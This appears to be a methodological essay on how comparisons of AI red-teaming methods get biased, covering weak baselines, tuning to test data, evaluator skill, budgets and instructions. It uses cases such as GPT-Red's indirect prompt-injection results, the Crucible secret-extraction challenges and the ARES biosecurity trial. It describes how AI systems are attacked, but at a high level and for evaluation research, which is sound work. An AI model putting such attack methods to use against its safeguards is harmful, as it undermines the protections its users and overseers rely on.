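The simplest way to win a comparison is to choose a weak rival. Felson and Glantz report that sponsors of drug trials often choose a comparison drug that is "easy to beat", and that this drug tends to do worse in their trials than in others. They give the example of an injection for arthritic knees that did remarkably well in two trials sponsored by its manufacturer, but had no effect in a third, where it was the comparison treatment for another company's product.

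AI safety researchers may choose a weak rival for their method simply because it is convenient. They may use crowdworkers instead of specialists because crowdworkers are easier to recruit, or use an old test set to represent automated evaluation even though developers have had years to train their models on similar questions. Researchers can also weaken a good rival without noticing. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, observe that researchers tend to accept the result when a programming error makes a competing method do badly, but would look for the error if their own method did as badly.

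They consider the most subtle problem to be a related one, in which researchers adjust a new method to the same data they later use to show that it works. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of its attacker software on the same 100 goals, and every version really has a 50% chance of success. Luck will typically move each version's score by about 5 percentage points. If the versions' luck is independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average. The team then publishes this score beside the 50% scored by a rival method that it ran once. On 100 new goals, the nine-point lead would vanish. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, because people normally develop software by trying versions and keeping the best one.

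Test cases can favour a method even if nobody tunes it. A list of 100 harmful requests suits software, because people lose attention partway through, while an instruction to find something worrying that nobody has thought of suits people. Boulesteix and colleagues recommend defining the range of cases that matters and sampling from it, ideally at random. They found that a typical comparison in their field used only about five data sets, so few that one or two convenient choices could change which method wins.

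The choice of target model can influence a comparison of evaluation methods, much as a sponsor can influence a drug trial by choosing which patients to admit. AI systems have different weaknesses partly because their developers trained them on different attacks. If a developer has trained a model to resist automated attacks, automated red-teaming will probably find fewer weaknesses in it than in a model without that training, while human testers may do about as well on both.

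The measure of success may also reflect what the sponsor cares about. *Ethics of randomised controlled trials* (2004), a commentary on Fries and Krishnan, argues that companies are often interested in different outcomes from patients and clinicians. In the invented test of the health chatbot, each arm came first on one of four measures, so the choice of measure decided the winner. A team that tries many measures is also more likely to find a favourable one. If two methods are equally good and a team tests ten independent measures at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one will significantly favour the team's own method is about 22%.

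Readers then see only the results that are published. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams with the same promising idea, which doesn't work. Eight teams get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth gets a good result by luck, and the tenth gets one by repeatedly adjusting the method. Readers find two papers in favour of the idea and none against.

### How new methods fare in their inventors' papers

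Boulesteix and colleagues searched about 5,100 articles published between 2010 and 2012 in seven computational journals to see how often new methods win. They looked only at software that learns from labelled examples to sort things into categories, and found 55 articles that compared at least two such methods on real data.

Of these articles, 43 introduced a new method, and none concluded that the new method was worse than existing ones. The other 12 compared only existing methods, and five of those found no clear winner. The pattern is less extreme than in the rheumatology trials, because only about a third of the 43 claimed that the new method was better in general. Another third or so said that it performed about as well as existing methods and had some other advantage, such as speed, and the rest claimed no particular advantage. Boulesteix and colleagues acknowledge that this classification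 was subjective. Fries and Krishnan's defence also applies here, because few people write up a method that failed in its first tests.

Boulesteix and colleagues conclude that a new method's inventors can show that it is promising but should leave the real comparison to others. They define a neutral comparison study by three criteria:

- The comparison is the main purpose of the article, which does not set out to introduce a new method.
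- The authors are reasonably neutral. Someone who published one of the methods six months ago is less neutral than someone who has used several of them as a consultant.
- The authors choose the measures, methods and data sets in a rational way.

The second criterion deals with researcher allegiance, but neutral researchers can still choose badly. They might pick an outdated version of a method because it was the easiest to install, or use a popular set of test cases that happens to suit one side. The third criterion is meant to prevent this. "Rational" is a loose word, but in practice it means the authors should give reasons that a supporter of any of the methods could accept.

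Boulesteix and colleagues also consider a way to get a neutral comparison from a paper that introduces a new method. If the paper compares its method with three older ones, the inventors have no obvious reason to care how the older three rank against each other, so readers could use that part of the results. But the inventors may have spent little effort on any of the older methods, which hurts some methods more than others.

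Boulesteix and colleagues warn that inventors may also search for data sets on which their method wins, pick the settings that favour it and leave out the best competitors. Together, such choices can make a method look better than its competitors when it is not. For example, a team might plan to compare its new attacker model with three existing ones on five targets, and find no general advantage in the full results. It could then drop one target because the answers were often garbled, leave out the strongest competitor because it is slow to run, and report only the longer conversations because real attackers are persistent. If the new model happened to do well in the remaining comparisons, it would now look superior.

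Each of these decisions has a plausible justification, and a reader who saw only the final version could not tell what the team had left out. If the team had published its plan beforehand, the reader could spot every change.

### GPT-Red and the human competitors

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* introduced an automated red-teamer of the same name and reported that it succeeded on 84% of scenarios against the model GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for humans.

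The scenarios involved indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read while it works, such as an email or a web page. They came from a public competition that the company Gray Swan AI held in late 2025, and OpenAI ran GPT-Red in an internal copy of the competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, and the technical paper *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the software.

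| | People in the competition | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Whatever experience the 464 participants had | Training on a scale similar to OpenAI's largest post-training runs |
| Time | Three weeks, with GPT-5.1 available for only part of it | Not disclosed |
| Attempts | About 272,000 on 13 models, with fewer on GPT-5.1 than on any other | Repeated trial attacks before a final one; the main text gives no total |
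| Feedback | The target's response to each attempt, and a judge's scores on request | In its usual set-up, the target's full response, feedback from model judges and often the probabilities behind the target's words |
| View of the scenario | The whole conversation up to the attack | Usually the latest user message and the material to be altered |
| Reward | A share of $40,000 in prizes | Not applicable |

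People saw more of each scenario, but GPT-Red had richer feedback and had practised on a huge number of similar tasks. It is also unclear whether they faced exactly the same target, because the competition switched off GPT-5.1's step-by-step reasoning and the main text of the technical paper does not say whether OpenAI did the same.

The human figure of 13% for GPT-5.1 is harder to interpret. It is apparently not the share of scenarios in which somebody succeeded, because Dziemian and colleagues report that participants broke at least 35.1% of the scenarios on every model. It may be an average success rate for individual human attacks, since Wallace and colleagues describe their measure as an average attack success rate. That would be plausible, because 12.8% of the attacks that participants submitted for judging succeeded across all 13 models, although the rate for GPT-5.1 alone may well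 be different.

If 13% is the success rate of one human submission, it is being compared with the success rate of an attack that GPT-Red had already tested and revised. People revised their attacks too, but they didn't have to wait for a good one before submitting. With a 13% chance each time, 13 independent submissions would include at least one success 84% of the time. Some scenarios are much harder than others, so this doesn't show that 13 submissions would match GPT-Red, but the size of the gap does depend on what OpenAI counted. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a prize competition with more than 500 participants, in which people succeeded on every scenario.

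In the technical paper, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without first trying it on the target. It did much better when it could test its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still. Practice against the target therefore accounts for a good part of the 84%, and GPT-Red's special training accounts for a further part. By Boulesteix and colleagues' reasoning, the similar results for humans and GPT-5.5 are also less likely to reflect the developers' hopes, because neither was the product being presented, although OpenAI also built GPT-5.5.

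OpenAI's comparison does well on some of the listed choices. Gray Swan, rather than OpenAI, designed the test cases for a contest between people, with advice from several laboratories and government institutes. GPT-Red was trained on different scenarios, so it was not tuned to its test cases in the way the 20 versions of attacker software were.

The human baseline is a weaker part of the comparison. OpenAI took the human result from attacks written months earlier, in the first round of a competition, instead of recruiting people to compete with GPT-Red. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of that competition between late 2025 and August 2026. People may have improved in the later rounds, and the software certainly improved over the same months.

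The format also gave no credit for discovering new kinds of failure, which people may be good at, because each scenario fixed in advance what the attacker had to achieve and where the instructions would go. Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that their result does not make GPT-Red universally better than human red-teamers, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss. Their paper also fails the first criterion for a neutral comparison study, because its purpose is to introduce GPT-Red. It provides good evidence that GPT-Red is a strong attacker, but much weaker evidence about how far it outperforms people.

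The choice of target may matter most. GPT-5.1 was an obvious choice because the competition had produced human results for it. It also came before OpenAI began training its models on attacks from early versions of GPT-Red, with GPT-5.2 according to the technical paper or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red itself, and GPT-Red's success rate against that model was below 4% on a copy of the same competition. The rate was 0.05% for direct prompt injections, which arrive in the conversation itself and are a different task from the one behind the 84%.

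When OpenAI reran the human attacks from 2025 on GPT-5.6, none really worked. But those attacks were written for older models, and the attackers had no chance to adapt them. The main text of the technical paper reports no new human attempts on GPT-5.6. If skilled people could succeed on, say, 10% of the scenarios, they would beat GPT-Red on this target after losing badly to it on the earlier one. Nobody has shown that they could, and a model that has learned to resist GPT-Red may have become harder for everyone to attack.

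The opposite bias is also possible. Wallace and colleagues say that developers commonly train models to resist attacks from human red-teamers, among other sources. A model trained heavily against human attacks would make human red-teamers look weak and a new kind of attack software look strong, and GPT-5.1 may have been such a model. To separate a method's strength from the effect of the target's training, researchers would need to run both methods again on several models, including some trained mainly against human attacks and some trained mainly against automated ones.

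## Separating the method from the people who use it

A study that compares evaluation methods always measures the people using them as well. If senior physicians review a health chatbot's answers while students red-team it, and the physicians find more flaws, the reason could be either the review method or the physicians' seniority. The closest precedent for these comparisons is from the 1990s, when usability researchers had the same problem comparing expert inspection of software with user testing.

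### Five experiments on finding faults in software

In user testing, researchers watch people try to use a program. In an inspection, evaluators examine the program themselves and predict where users will have trouble. Heuristic evaluation is a type of inspection in which evaluators check the program against a short list of general principles. In a cognitive walkthrough, another type, they go through a task step by step and ask whether a user would know what to do. Gray and Salzman (1998), in *Damaged Merchandise?*, re-examined five influential experiments on such methods and concluded that all five had serious problems showing what caused their results.

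Jeffries and colleagues (1991) compared four methods on a visual interface for the Unix operating system. Four usability specialists did what the study called a heuristic evaluation. One team of three software engineers worked from a long list of guidelines, another team of three did a cognitive walkthrough, and a specialist ran user tests with six people. Jeffries and colleagues concluded that heuristic evaluation found the most problems, including more of the serious ones, with the least effort. But it was the only inspection method that specialists used, and they had two weeks to work at their own pace, while the engineers apparently finished in one sitting. The guidelines team did best at finding general and recurring problems, but two of its three members had already spent 40 and 20 hours with the interface, so their familiarity may have helped more than the guidelines did.

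Karat and colleagues (1992) had a stronger design. They randomly assigned 48 people to user testing, individual walkthroughs or walkthroughs in pairs, and used two office programs. User testing found the most problems. It found 21 significant problem areas that the walkthroughs missed, while the walkthroughs found only three that user testing missed. These results contradict their claim that the two methods were complementary because each caught different problems. Pairs reported more instances of problems than individuals but the same average number of problem areas, so the claim that pairs did better in some areas depended on the measure. The statistical tests also did not account for how much the participants differed.

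Desurvire and colleagues (1992) had specialists, engineers and non-experts try two inspection methods, with three people in each group. They reported that specialists using heuristic evaluation named almost twice as many problems of certain kinds as specialists doing a cognitive walkthrough. The group totals were five against three for problems that made users fail a task, and four against two for minor annoyances. The same three engineers used both methods, so they already knew the program when they started the second. Gray and Salzman counted 57 claims that treated a difference between two numbers as real, and thought nobody could safely conclude anything about the methods from this experiment.

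Even a study with larger groups can fail to separate the method from the people using it. In Nielsen (1992), 31 students, 19 usability specialists and 14 usability specialists who also specialised in the type of system under test carried out a heuristic evaluation. Nielsen treated every problem that anyone named as real, and nobody worked without the heuristics, so the experiment could not show how much the heuristics had contributed. Nielsen and Phillips (1993) compared ways of estimating how long users would take over a task. Specialists with an average of nine years' experience used one method, and undergraduates doing a class assignment used the other.

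### One strong evaluator in a group of three

Gray and Salzman use the word "wildcard" for a participant who is much better or worse than average. Suppose most evaluators find 10 flaws in a chatbot, but one finds 25. In a group of three, this person raises the average from 10 to 15, and the group's method looks 50% better than it is. In a group of 20, the average rises only to 10.75.

Ordinary differences between people can be large enough to distort a comparison of methods. In the Nielsen and Phillips experiment, the specialists' time estimates had a standard deviation of 52% of their mean, even when they could try the running program. If evaluators differed that much in how many flaws they found, and the numbers followed a bell curve, two groups of three using the same method would typically differ by about a third of the average, and two groups of 20 by about 13%.

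Desurvire and colleagues defended their groups of three by citing advice that three evaluators are enough for a heuristic evaluation. That advice is about finding problems in a product, and three people may well find most of the important ones. Comparing methods takes many more people. The studies behind the advice used between 12 and 34 participants, or three groups of 14 to 31. A laboratory could make the same mistake by assuming that a red team large enough to test a chatbot is also large enough to represent red-teaming in a comparison study.

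### Sorting findings into another method's categories

Researchers often group findings into categories before counting them. In several usability experiments, they took the categories from one of the methods being compared, for example by sorting the problems from user tests under the principles of heuristic evaluation. Gray and Salzman argue that this biases the count, because people mostly find what they look for.

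Suppose researchers sort findings about the health chatbot into the ten types of harm that the attacker software was built to produce. All of the software's findings fit. A physician reports that the chatbot's advice to parents is correct but so reassuring that they might wait until morning to seek care. This finding fits none of the ten types, so the researchers might drop it, or put it under "other" with a dozen unrelated findings and count them all as one finding. Either way, the physicians appear to have found less than they did.

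Grouping problems into categories can also make two methods look more alike than they are. Gray and Salzman describe a case study by John and Mashyna in which a cognitive walkthrough predicted 18 problems that user testing could have found, and user testing found 37 that the walkthrough could have predicted. Only two problems were on both lists. The lists could have looked much more alike if the problems had been grouped under headings as broad as "menu problems", but a developer needs to know which menu item to repair.

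### What other researchers replied

Mackay, in *Triangulation within and across HCI disciplines* (HCI is human–computer interaction), praised the review but suggested that researchers should not rely on better experiments alone. No single study can deal with every threat to its conclusions, because tightly controlled experiments are less realistic than field studies, which are harder to control. Mackay therefore wanted researchers to replicate each other's work and to study the same question in several ways, which is what "triangulation" means here.

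Mackay describes an experiment on software that taught people to use a text editor. Participants learned commands equally well whether the advice matched what they were doing or arrived at random, but all but one enjoyed the relevant advice and disliked the random advice. Judging by test scores alone, the simpler random version would have seemed just as good.

Triangulation works only if the studies have different faults. If in every experiment specialists carry out the inspections and engineers carry out the walkthroughs, ten replications will repeat the same bias. A field study in which the same staff used both methods would add more.

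Before publication, one anonymous reviewer complained that Gray and Salzman treated practical advice in the five papers as if it were a claim about the data. Gray and Salzman replied that advice from experience was welcome if researchers labelled it as such. Others suggested that bad information was better than none, but the two said that as practitioners they would rather have relied on their own judgement. *Dogmas in the assessment of usability evaluation methods* (Hornbæk, 2010) later extended the critique to newer work and criticised, among other things, that work's focus on which method is best.

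### People who chose to automate

Crucible is a website where people practise attacking AI systems. In a typical challenge, a user tries to get a chatbot to reveal a secret. Mulla, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users who automated their attempts eventually solved the challenge in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Each case covers all of one user's attempts at one challenge. About 2% of individual attempts succeeded overall.

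The users chose whether to automate. People who can write a script may know more about AI systems, and people who take the trouble to write one are probably more determined. Both differences would raise the automated success rate even if scripts did not help. Self-selection can also raise the manual success rate relative to the automated one. Mulla and colleagues point out that someone who can solve a challenge by hand in five minutes has little reason to automate, so quick successes tend to count as manual and harder cases as automated.

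Differences in challenge difficulty do not seem to explain the result. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although only a few users automated on some of them. But comparing users on the same challenge does not control for differences between the users.

Differences in persistence alone could produce a gap in success rates, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of all users give up early and solve 30% of their challenges, while the other half persist and solve 70%, whatever tools they use. One in ten of the persistent users writes a script. The automated group is then 5% of all users and succeeds 70% of the time, while everyone else succeeds about 49% of the time. That is close to the published result, even though the scripts made no difference. This may not be what happened on Crucible, but the two published percentages are not enough to rule it out.

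The definition of automation also depended partly on persistence. Mulla and colleagues had to infer from the platform's logs who had used automation, so they divided the logs into sessions, each a run of requests with gaps of no more than five minutes. Their initial rules labelled sessions of 10 or fewer requests as manual, and sessions of more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, as automated. They trained a classifier on these labels and some they had assigned by hand, and the number of requests was its strongest signal. Two language models then examined the sessions the classifier had flagged. In the final data, 868 of 19,823 sessions counted as automated.

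Under the initial rules, someone who sends six requests, gets bored and leaves counts as a manual failure, even if a script sent the requests. Such users lower the manual success rate, while those who succeed on the sixth request count as manual successes and raise it. The net effect depends on how many users gave up early, and 41% of users never solved any challenge.

A further rule probably favoured automation. If any of a user's sessions on a challenge counted as automated, all of that user's sessions on it did. Mulla and colleagues say that they probably mislabelled some manual sessions as automated. If this happened to 2% of manual sessions, independently of each other, a manual user with one session on a challenge would have a 2% chance of ending up in the wrong group, and one with 20 sessions would have a 33% chance. The most persistent manual users would therefore be the most likely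 to be counted as automated.

Of the 347 automated cases, 187 were mixed, meaning that the user worked both by hand and with automation. The success rate was 63.1% in the mixed cases and 76.9% in the purely automated ones, so including the mixed cases lowered the success rate for automation. Counting them as manual instead would have given rates of 76.9% for automated cases and about 48% for manual ones, a wider gap than the published one. But including them also credited automation with whatever the users had learned by hand. And if someone failed by hand and then wrote a script, the failure wasn't counted in the manual group, which slightly raised that group's success rate.

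All seven authors work for Dreadnode, the security company that built the Crucible platform and has a stake in people finding it useful. The phrase "automation advantage" in the title suggests that automation caused the difference. But Mulla and colleagues report the mixed cases separately and describe several of the selection problems themselves. Their data are good evidence that users who ended up automating solved more of the challenges they tried, but the study cannot show whether the same users would have solved fewer by hand.

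### Letting chance choose

Random assignment would separate a script's effect from that of the people who use it, because skill and determination would no longer affect who was given a script. The researchers would have to count each volunteer in their assigned group, including those who quit or switched. If they moved the switchers to the other group or left out those who quit, persistence would influence the result again.

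Random assignment balances large groups better than small ones. If researchers randomly divide six experts, two of them outstanding, into two groups of three, there is a 40% chance that both outstanding experts will be in the same group. Specialists are scarce and expensive, so many studies of AI evaluation methods will have groups about this small.

A crossover design separates the effect of a method from the skill of its users by having every person use both methods. Suppose three experts find 4, 9 and 20 flaws by hand, and 6, 12 and 24 with software. The counts vary far more between experts than between methods, so a study that gave each method to different people could easily make the worse method look better. Comparing each expert's two counts shows that all three find more flaws with software.

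The order matters because people learn about the target while using the first method. Researchers usually have half the participants start with each method, which is called counterbalancing. This spreads the benefit of practice evenly, but only if each method prepares people equally well for the other. Suppose experts find 20 flaws with software, whether they use it first or second. They find 10 by hand if they do that first, but 16 if they have already learned the chatbot's weaknesses from using the software. The average by hand is then 13, so the software appears to have an advantage of seven flaws when its true advantage is 10. Researchers can check for this by comparing only the first sessions, or reduce it by giving each person a different target for the second session.

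### Seven biologists who used both tools

The AI company Faculty used a crossover design to test ARES, its Automated Red-teaming Emulation System. Clarke (2026) describes in *Beyond manual red teaming* how ARES writes opening questions, holds conversations with the target, scores them for risk and uses the scores to choose new questions. An expert can take over any conversation. The trial therefore compared experts with and without the software's help, and did not test whether software on its own can outperform people.

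Seven biology experts from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the models Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B. They used ARES in one session and an ordinary chat interface in another, in counterbalanced order. Risk scores were generally higher with ARES, but not all the increases were statistically significant. The most consistent increase was on the "Willingness" criterion, which rose significantly for both models.

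This design removes the main weakness of the Crucible study. The same experts used both tools and did not choose between them, so a difference in biological knowledge or determination between groups cannot explain the result. Counterbalancing also removes a simple practice effect, although seven people cannot be split evenly between the two tool orders.

The experts still generated far more material with ARES, producing hundreds of conversations compared with a median of five per session in the chat interface, though some of those five ran to 50 messages. As with repeated attempts at one request, more conversations give more chances of seeing a bad answer, so an expert may well rate the same model as more willing after using ARES. Clarke attributes the higher scores to this wider coverage, and also warns that the scores need to reflect real risk and not the test's setup.

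Finding a larger number of dangerous conversations in the same time is a real advantage, and it is what Faculty built ARES to do. But the trial cannot show whether ARES produces better questions or just more of them. Several experts said that ARES drew out more detailed and actionable answers, while manual work was still better for creative or very specific lines of questioning.

The experts also knew which tool they were using. Faculty had developed ARES with SecureBio, so both the people who ran the trial and the organisation that supplied the experts had some stake in the tool. The trial was also small, with only seven experts. If the tool made no difference and each expert's score was equally likely to go up or down, all seven scores would move in the same direction about 1.6% of the time, and at least six would do so 12.5% of the time. By this simple test, even one expert who went against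 the trend would make the result inconclusive. Other tests use the size of each change and can detect less uniform effects, but with seven people they depend heavily on assumptions about how the scores vary.

### Two hundred findings from ten people

Even if seven experts produce thousands of conversations, a study should not treat those conversations as its sample, because findings from the same person resemble each other. A cardiologist will report many heart problems, and a tester who misunderstands the chatbot's rules will repeatedly report the same kind of false alarm. Twenty findings from one person therefore provide less information about a method than one finding from each of 20 people.

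The size of the loss depends on ρ, the correlation between two findings from the same person. It is 0 if they are no more alike than findings from different people, and 1 if they are identical on whatever the study measures, such as whether the finding is real. Suppose each person contributes m findings and each finding has variance σ². The variance of their sum consists of m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the person's average:

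σ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] ÷ m.

If the findings were independent, this variance would be σ² ÷ m, so the correlation multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which statisticians call the design effect. For 20 findings per person and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. Ten people with 20 findings each produce 200 findings, but these provide only as much information as about 30 independent ones (200 ÷ 6.7).

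| People | Findings per person | Total findings | Equivalent independent findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 30 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 31 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 54 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 60 |

Asking the same ten people for twice as many findings adds almost nothing, while recruiting ten more people doubles the information. If findings from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, ten people can provide at most the equivalent of about 33 independent findings, however many they report.

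Treating findings from the same person as independent can make a chance difference look convincing. Suppose two arms each report 200 findings, of which 60% are real in one arm and 48% in the other. If the findings were independent, the 12-percentage-point gap would have a standard error of about 5 points and would be statistically significant. With ten people per arm and a correlation of 0.3 between findings from the same person, the standard error is about 13 points, so a gap of this size could easily be chance.

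Sometimes the right unit to count is a group rather than a person. Gray and Salzman note that the engineers in the Jeffries experiment worked in teams, and that one specialist ran all the user tests. They therefore put the sample size at four for heuristic evaluation and one for each of the other three methods. Karat and colleagues treated each pair of evaluators as one unit and recruited as many pairs as individuals.

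For attacker software, the unit is normally a complete run from a fresh start. The software may find a successful approach in one run and miss it in another, so researchers need several runs to learn how well it usually does, just as they need several people to test a manual method. They still learn little about automated red-teaming in general from repeated runs with one attacker model, because a different model might search differently.

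The Crucible figures have the same complication. The average user tried about four challenges, so appears in the data about four times, and one user made 37,698 of the 214,271 attempts. Counting cases instead of attempts, as Mulla and colleagues did, stops that user from dominating the success rates, but estimates of the rates' uncertainty should still group the cases by user.

### Whether a method exists apart from its users

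All these designs assume that researchers can separate a method from the people who use it. Woolrych, Hornbæk and two colleagues, who had all published comparisons of usability evaluation methods, think this is largely an illusion. In *Ingredients and Meals Rather Than Recipes* (2011), they argue that each method is a loose, incomplete collection of resources, such as a list of principles, a set of tasks and a form for reporting problems. Practitioners adapt these to each project and supply the rest from their own knowledge. On this view, an experiment meant to compare two methods actually compares two particular settings in which people used them.

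Usability studies provide good evidence that evaluators contribute a lot to a method's results. When Jeffries and colleagues asked evaluators how they had found each problem, those using guidelines attributed 34% of the problems to previous experience with the system and 23% to side effects, such as noticing a fault in a menu while checking something else. The guidelines directly produced fewer than half of their findings. In later studies of heuristic evaluation, a more detailed form for reporting problems raised the precision of the findings from 31% to between 48% and 63%. That improvement was large enough to decide many comparisons between methods, even though the inspection method stayed the same.

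Different teams can also get very different results from the same product. Ignore the Code's *Usability Testing* (2009) quotes figures from a 2003 exercise in which several teams reported 340 usability problems between them. Only nine of these appeared in more than half the teams' reports, and 205 appeared only once. Some of this variation may come from teams describing the same problem differently, but a study with one team per method would have had little chance of separating the effect of the method from the effect of the team.

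The objection applies more strongly to human red-teaming than to an automated evaluation with fixed questions, settings and scoring software. Woolrych and colleagues observe that user testing does not specify what to test, with whom or how, and human red-teaming is much the same. A study that compares human red-teaming with an automated evaluation may therefore describe the automated evaluation quite accurately but cover only one of many possible forms of human red-teaming.

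Comparisons are still useful. A company choosing between its own clinicians and a particular attacker program can find out which works better on its chatbot without reaching a general conclusion about red-teaming. Researchers who want a broader conclusion can recruit several teams for each method and report how much the teams differ. Suppose four teams of clinicians find 5, 9, 14 and 16 of a chatbot's 20 flaws, while four runs of the program find 10, 11, 11 and 12. Both methods average 11, but a hospital that can afford only one team or one run might still prefer the program because it is less likely to find very few flaws.

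Woolrych and colleagues would prefer that researchers change one resource at a time and study how people combine resources in real projects. The ARES trial partly did this, since the people stayed the same and the tool changed. A larger version could have both novices and experts work with and without the software. If the software helped novices find six more flaws but experts only one more, its value would depend on who used it.

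## Equal effort, access and instructions

Assigning people to methods at random keeps differences in skill from favouring one arm, but researchers still decide how much money, information and guidance each arm gets. Treating every arm equally is difficult because making two arms equal in one unit usually makes them unequal in another.

### Equal attempts or equal dollars

Suppose human testers find 10 distinct failures in 500 attempts that cost $10,000, and attacker software finds 30 in 50,000 attempts that cost $2,000.

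| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 1,000 attempts | 20 | 0.6 |
| Cost per failure | $1,000 | $67 |

People find about 33 times as many failures per attempt as software does, but software finds 15 times as many per dollar. With a limit of 500 attempts each, the software would cost $20 to run and probably find nothing. With a budget of $2,000 each, people could make only 100 attempts and would find about two failures. Both limits sound fair, but the choice between them practically decides which method wins. Equal hours would not solve this problem, because the software's result would then depend on how many computers it ran on.

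Published comparisons can leave it unclear which resource the methods had in equal amounts. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested their own automated system against several alternatives, including three AI safety experts, on an open model from OpenAI. They report that every method had the same query budget, and that their system found 47 vulnerabilities while the experts found 12. They call this a 3.9 times higher discovery rate, but they define that rate as vulnerabilities per unit of time.

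Since 47 ÷ 12 is 3.9, the rates per hour can differ by that factor only if both methods took the same amount of time. That is hard to reconcile with both making the same number of queries. The system processes about 120 prompts a minute, so it could finish 1,000 prompts, the cap in its standard version, in under ten minutes. An expert who spent two minutes on each prompt would need about 33 hours. With equal queries, the system's rate per hour should therefore be far more than 3.9 times the experts' rate. If both methods took equal time instead, the system probably made far more queries.

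The cost figures are also incomplete. Wei and colleagues put the cost of their system at about $12.50 per vulnerability, counting fees and computing. They do not mention the cost of the experts who checked and scored the findings, and they give no price for the human arm, only an estimate that the system saves 3.9 hours of labour per vulnerability.

### Findings at every budget

Researchers can avoid choosing one budget by reporting how many findings each method has made at every level of spending. The invented example might continue like this:

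| Spending per arm | Failures found by people | Failures found by software |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 2 | 30 |
| $10,000 | 10 | 34 |
| $20,000 | 19 | 35 |
| $40,000 | 36 | 35 |

The software finds most of the failures it can find almost immediately, while the people keep finding new ones at a fairly steady rate. A study that stopped at $10,000 would report an easy win for software, and one that stopped at $40,000 would report a tie. The full curve is more useful than either result to a company with $12,000 to spend. Software alone would find about 34 failures, while spending $2,000 on software and $10,000 on people would find up to 40 if the software and the people found different failures.

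Wei and colleagues give part of such a curve for their own system. It found 47 vulnerabilities with a cap of 1,000 prompts, 49 with a cap of 2,000, and 52 with no cap. The second thousand prompts added only about two, so the curve had nearly levelled off at the standard cap. They did not publish the same figures for the experts, whose total of 12 might have risen to 14 or to 24 with twice the budget. They also plot findings over a 20-hour run, in which the competing methods level off early and their own system keeps finding more. That is somewhat hard to reconcile with the small gain from doubling the cap.

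Researchers who plot a cost curve have to decide which costs to include. Developing attacker software, for example, may take months. If a tool costs $30,000 to build and $2,000 each time it is used, the first use costs $32,000, but the average over 20 uses is $3,500. A hospital that can download the tool for free would reasonably count only the $2,000. Researchers can report the two costs separately so that readers can add up those they would have to pay.

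### When budgets should differ

If nobody would use two methods at the same scale, it makes more sense to give each its normal budget than to give them equal budgets. A laboratory that runs attacker software overnight would never stop it after 500 attempts, and no hospital would pay clinicians to make 50,000, so holding both methods to either number would test one of them under conditions that never occur. The result should be presented as a comparison of two working practices, with the cost of each beside its findings. Deciding what budget is normal gives researchers some freedom to favour one method, so they should be able to point to real users who spend that much.

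Researchers can also fix the result and measure the effort needed to reach it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time the institute's red-teamers took to find a jailbreak that works across many requests rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The institute used this measure to compare models, but researchers could use it to compare methods by measuring how much effort each one needs to find the same failure. This works only for failures that every method eventually finds. If a method is stopped before it finds the failure, researchers learn that it would have needed more effort, but not how much more.

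### What the testers are told

Two arms of a comparison can have the same budget but very different instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 that used human testers and 190 that used software. They identified thirteen ways in which the instructions vary. Some concern the text, such as its length, how narrowly it names a risk, and whether it gives examples or defines harm. Others concern the arrangements around it, including time limits, pay and the format for reporting findings. One exercise simply told people to make the AI "behave badly", while others named a single area of risk and divided it into subcategories. Human testers had between 30 minutes and two weeks.

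Feffer and colleagues then ran an experiment to see how much instructions matter. They started with five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each one for three risk domains (harm to people's autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) and three levels of detail, from the whole domain down to one specific harm, which made 45 instruction sets. An attacker model wrote 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five open models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results. The attacker, its search procedure and the model that judged the responses stayed the same throughout.

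| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate | How it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Broad 0.183, intermediate 0.161, specific 0.173 | Assigned |
| Length | Short 0.180, medium 0.149, long 0.192 | Only observed |
| Examples | With 0.217, without 0.144 | Only observed |
| Definitions of harm | With 0.151, without 0.187 | Only observed |

Feffer and colleagues also assigned the risk domain. A typical change of domain (one standard deviation in their statistical model) multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. Those changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The type of harm tested therefore mattered nearly as much as the target model, although these estimates are rough because they come from only three domains and five models.

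The best level of detail in the instructions depended on the risk. More specific instructions lowered the success rate for autonomy and physical harm. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, at 0.227, and the intermediate ones had the lowest, at 0.160. Using the same level of detail for every risk is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair.

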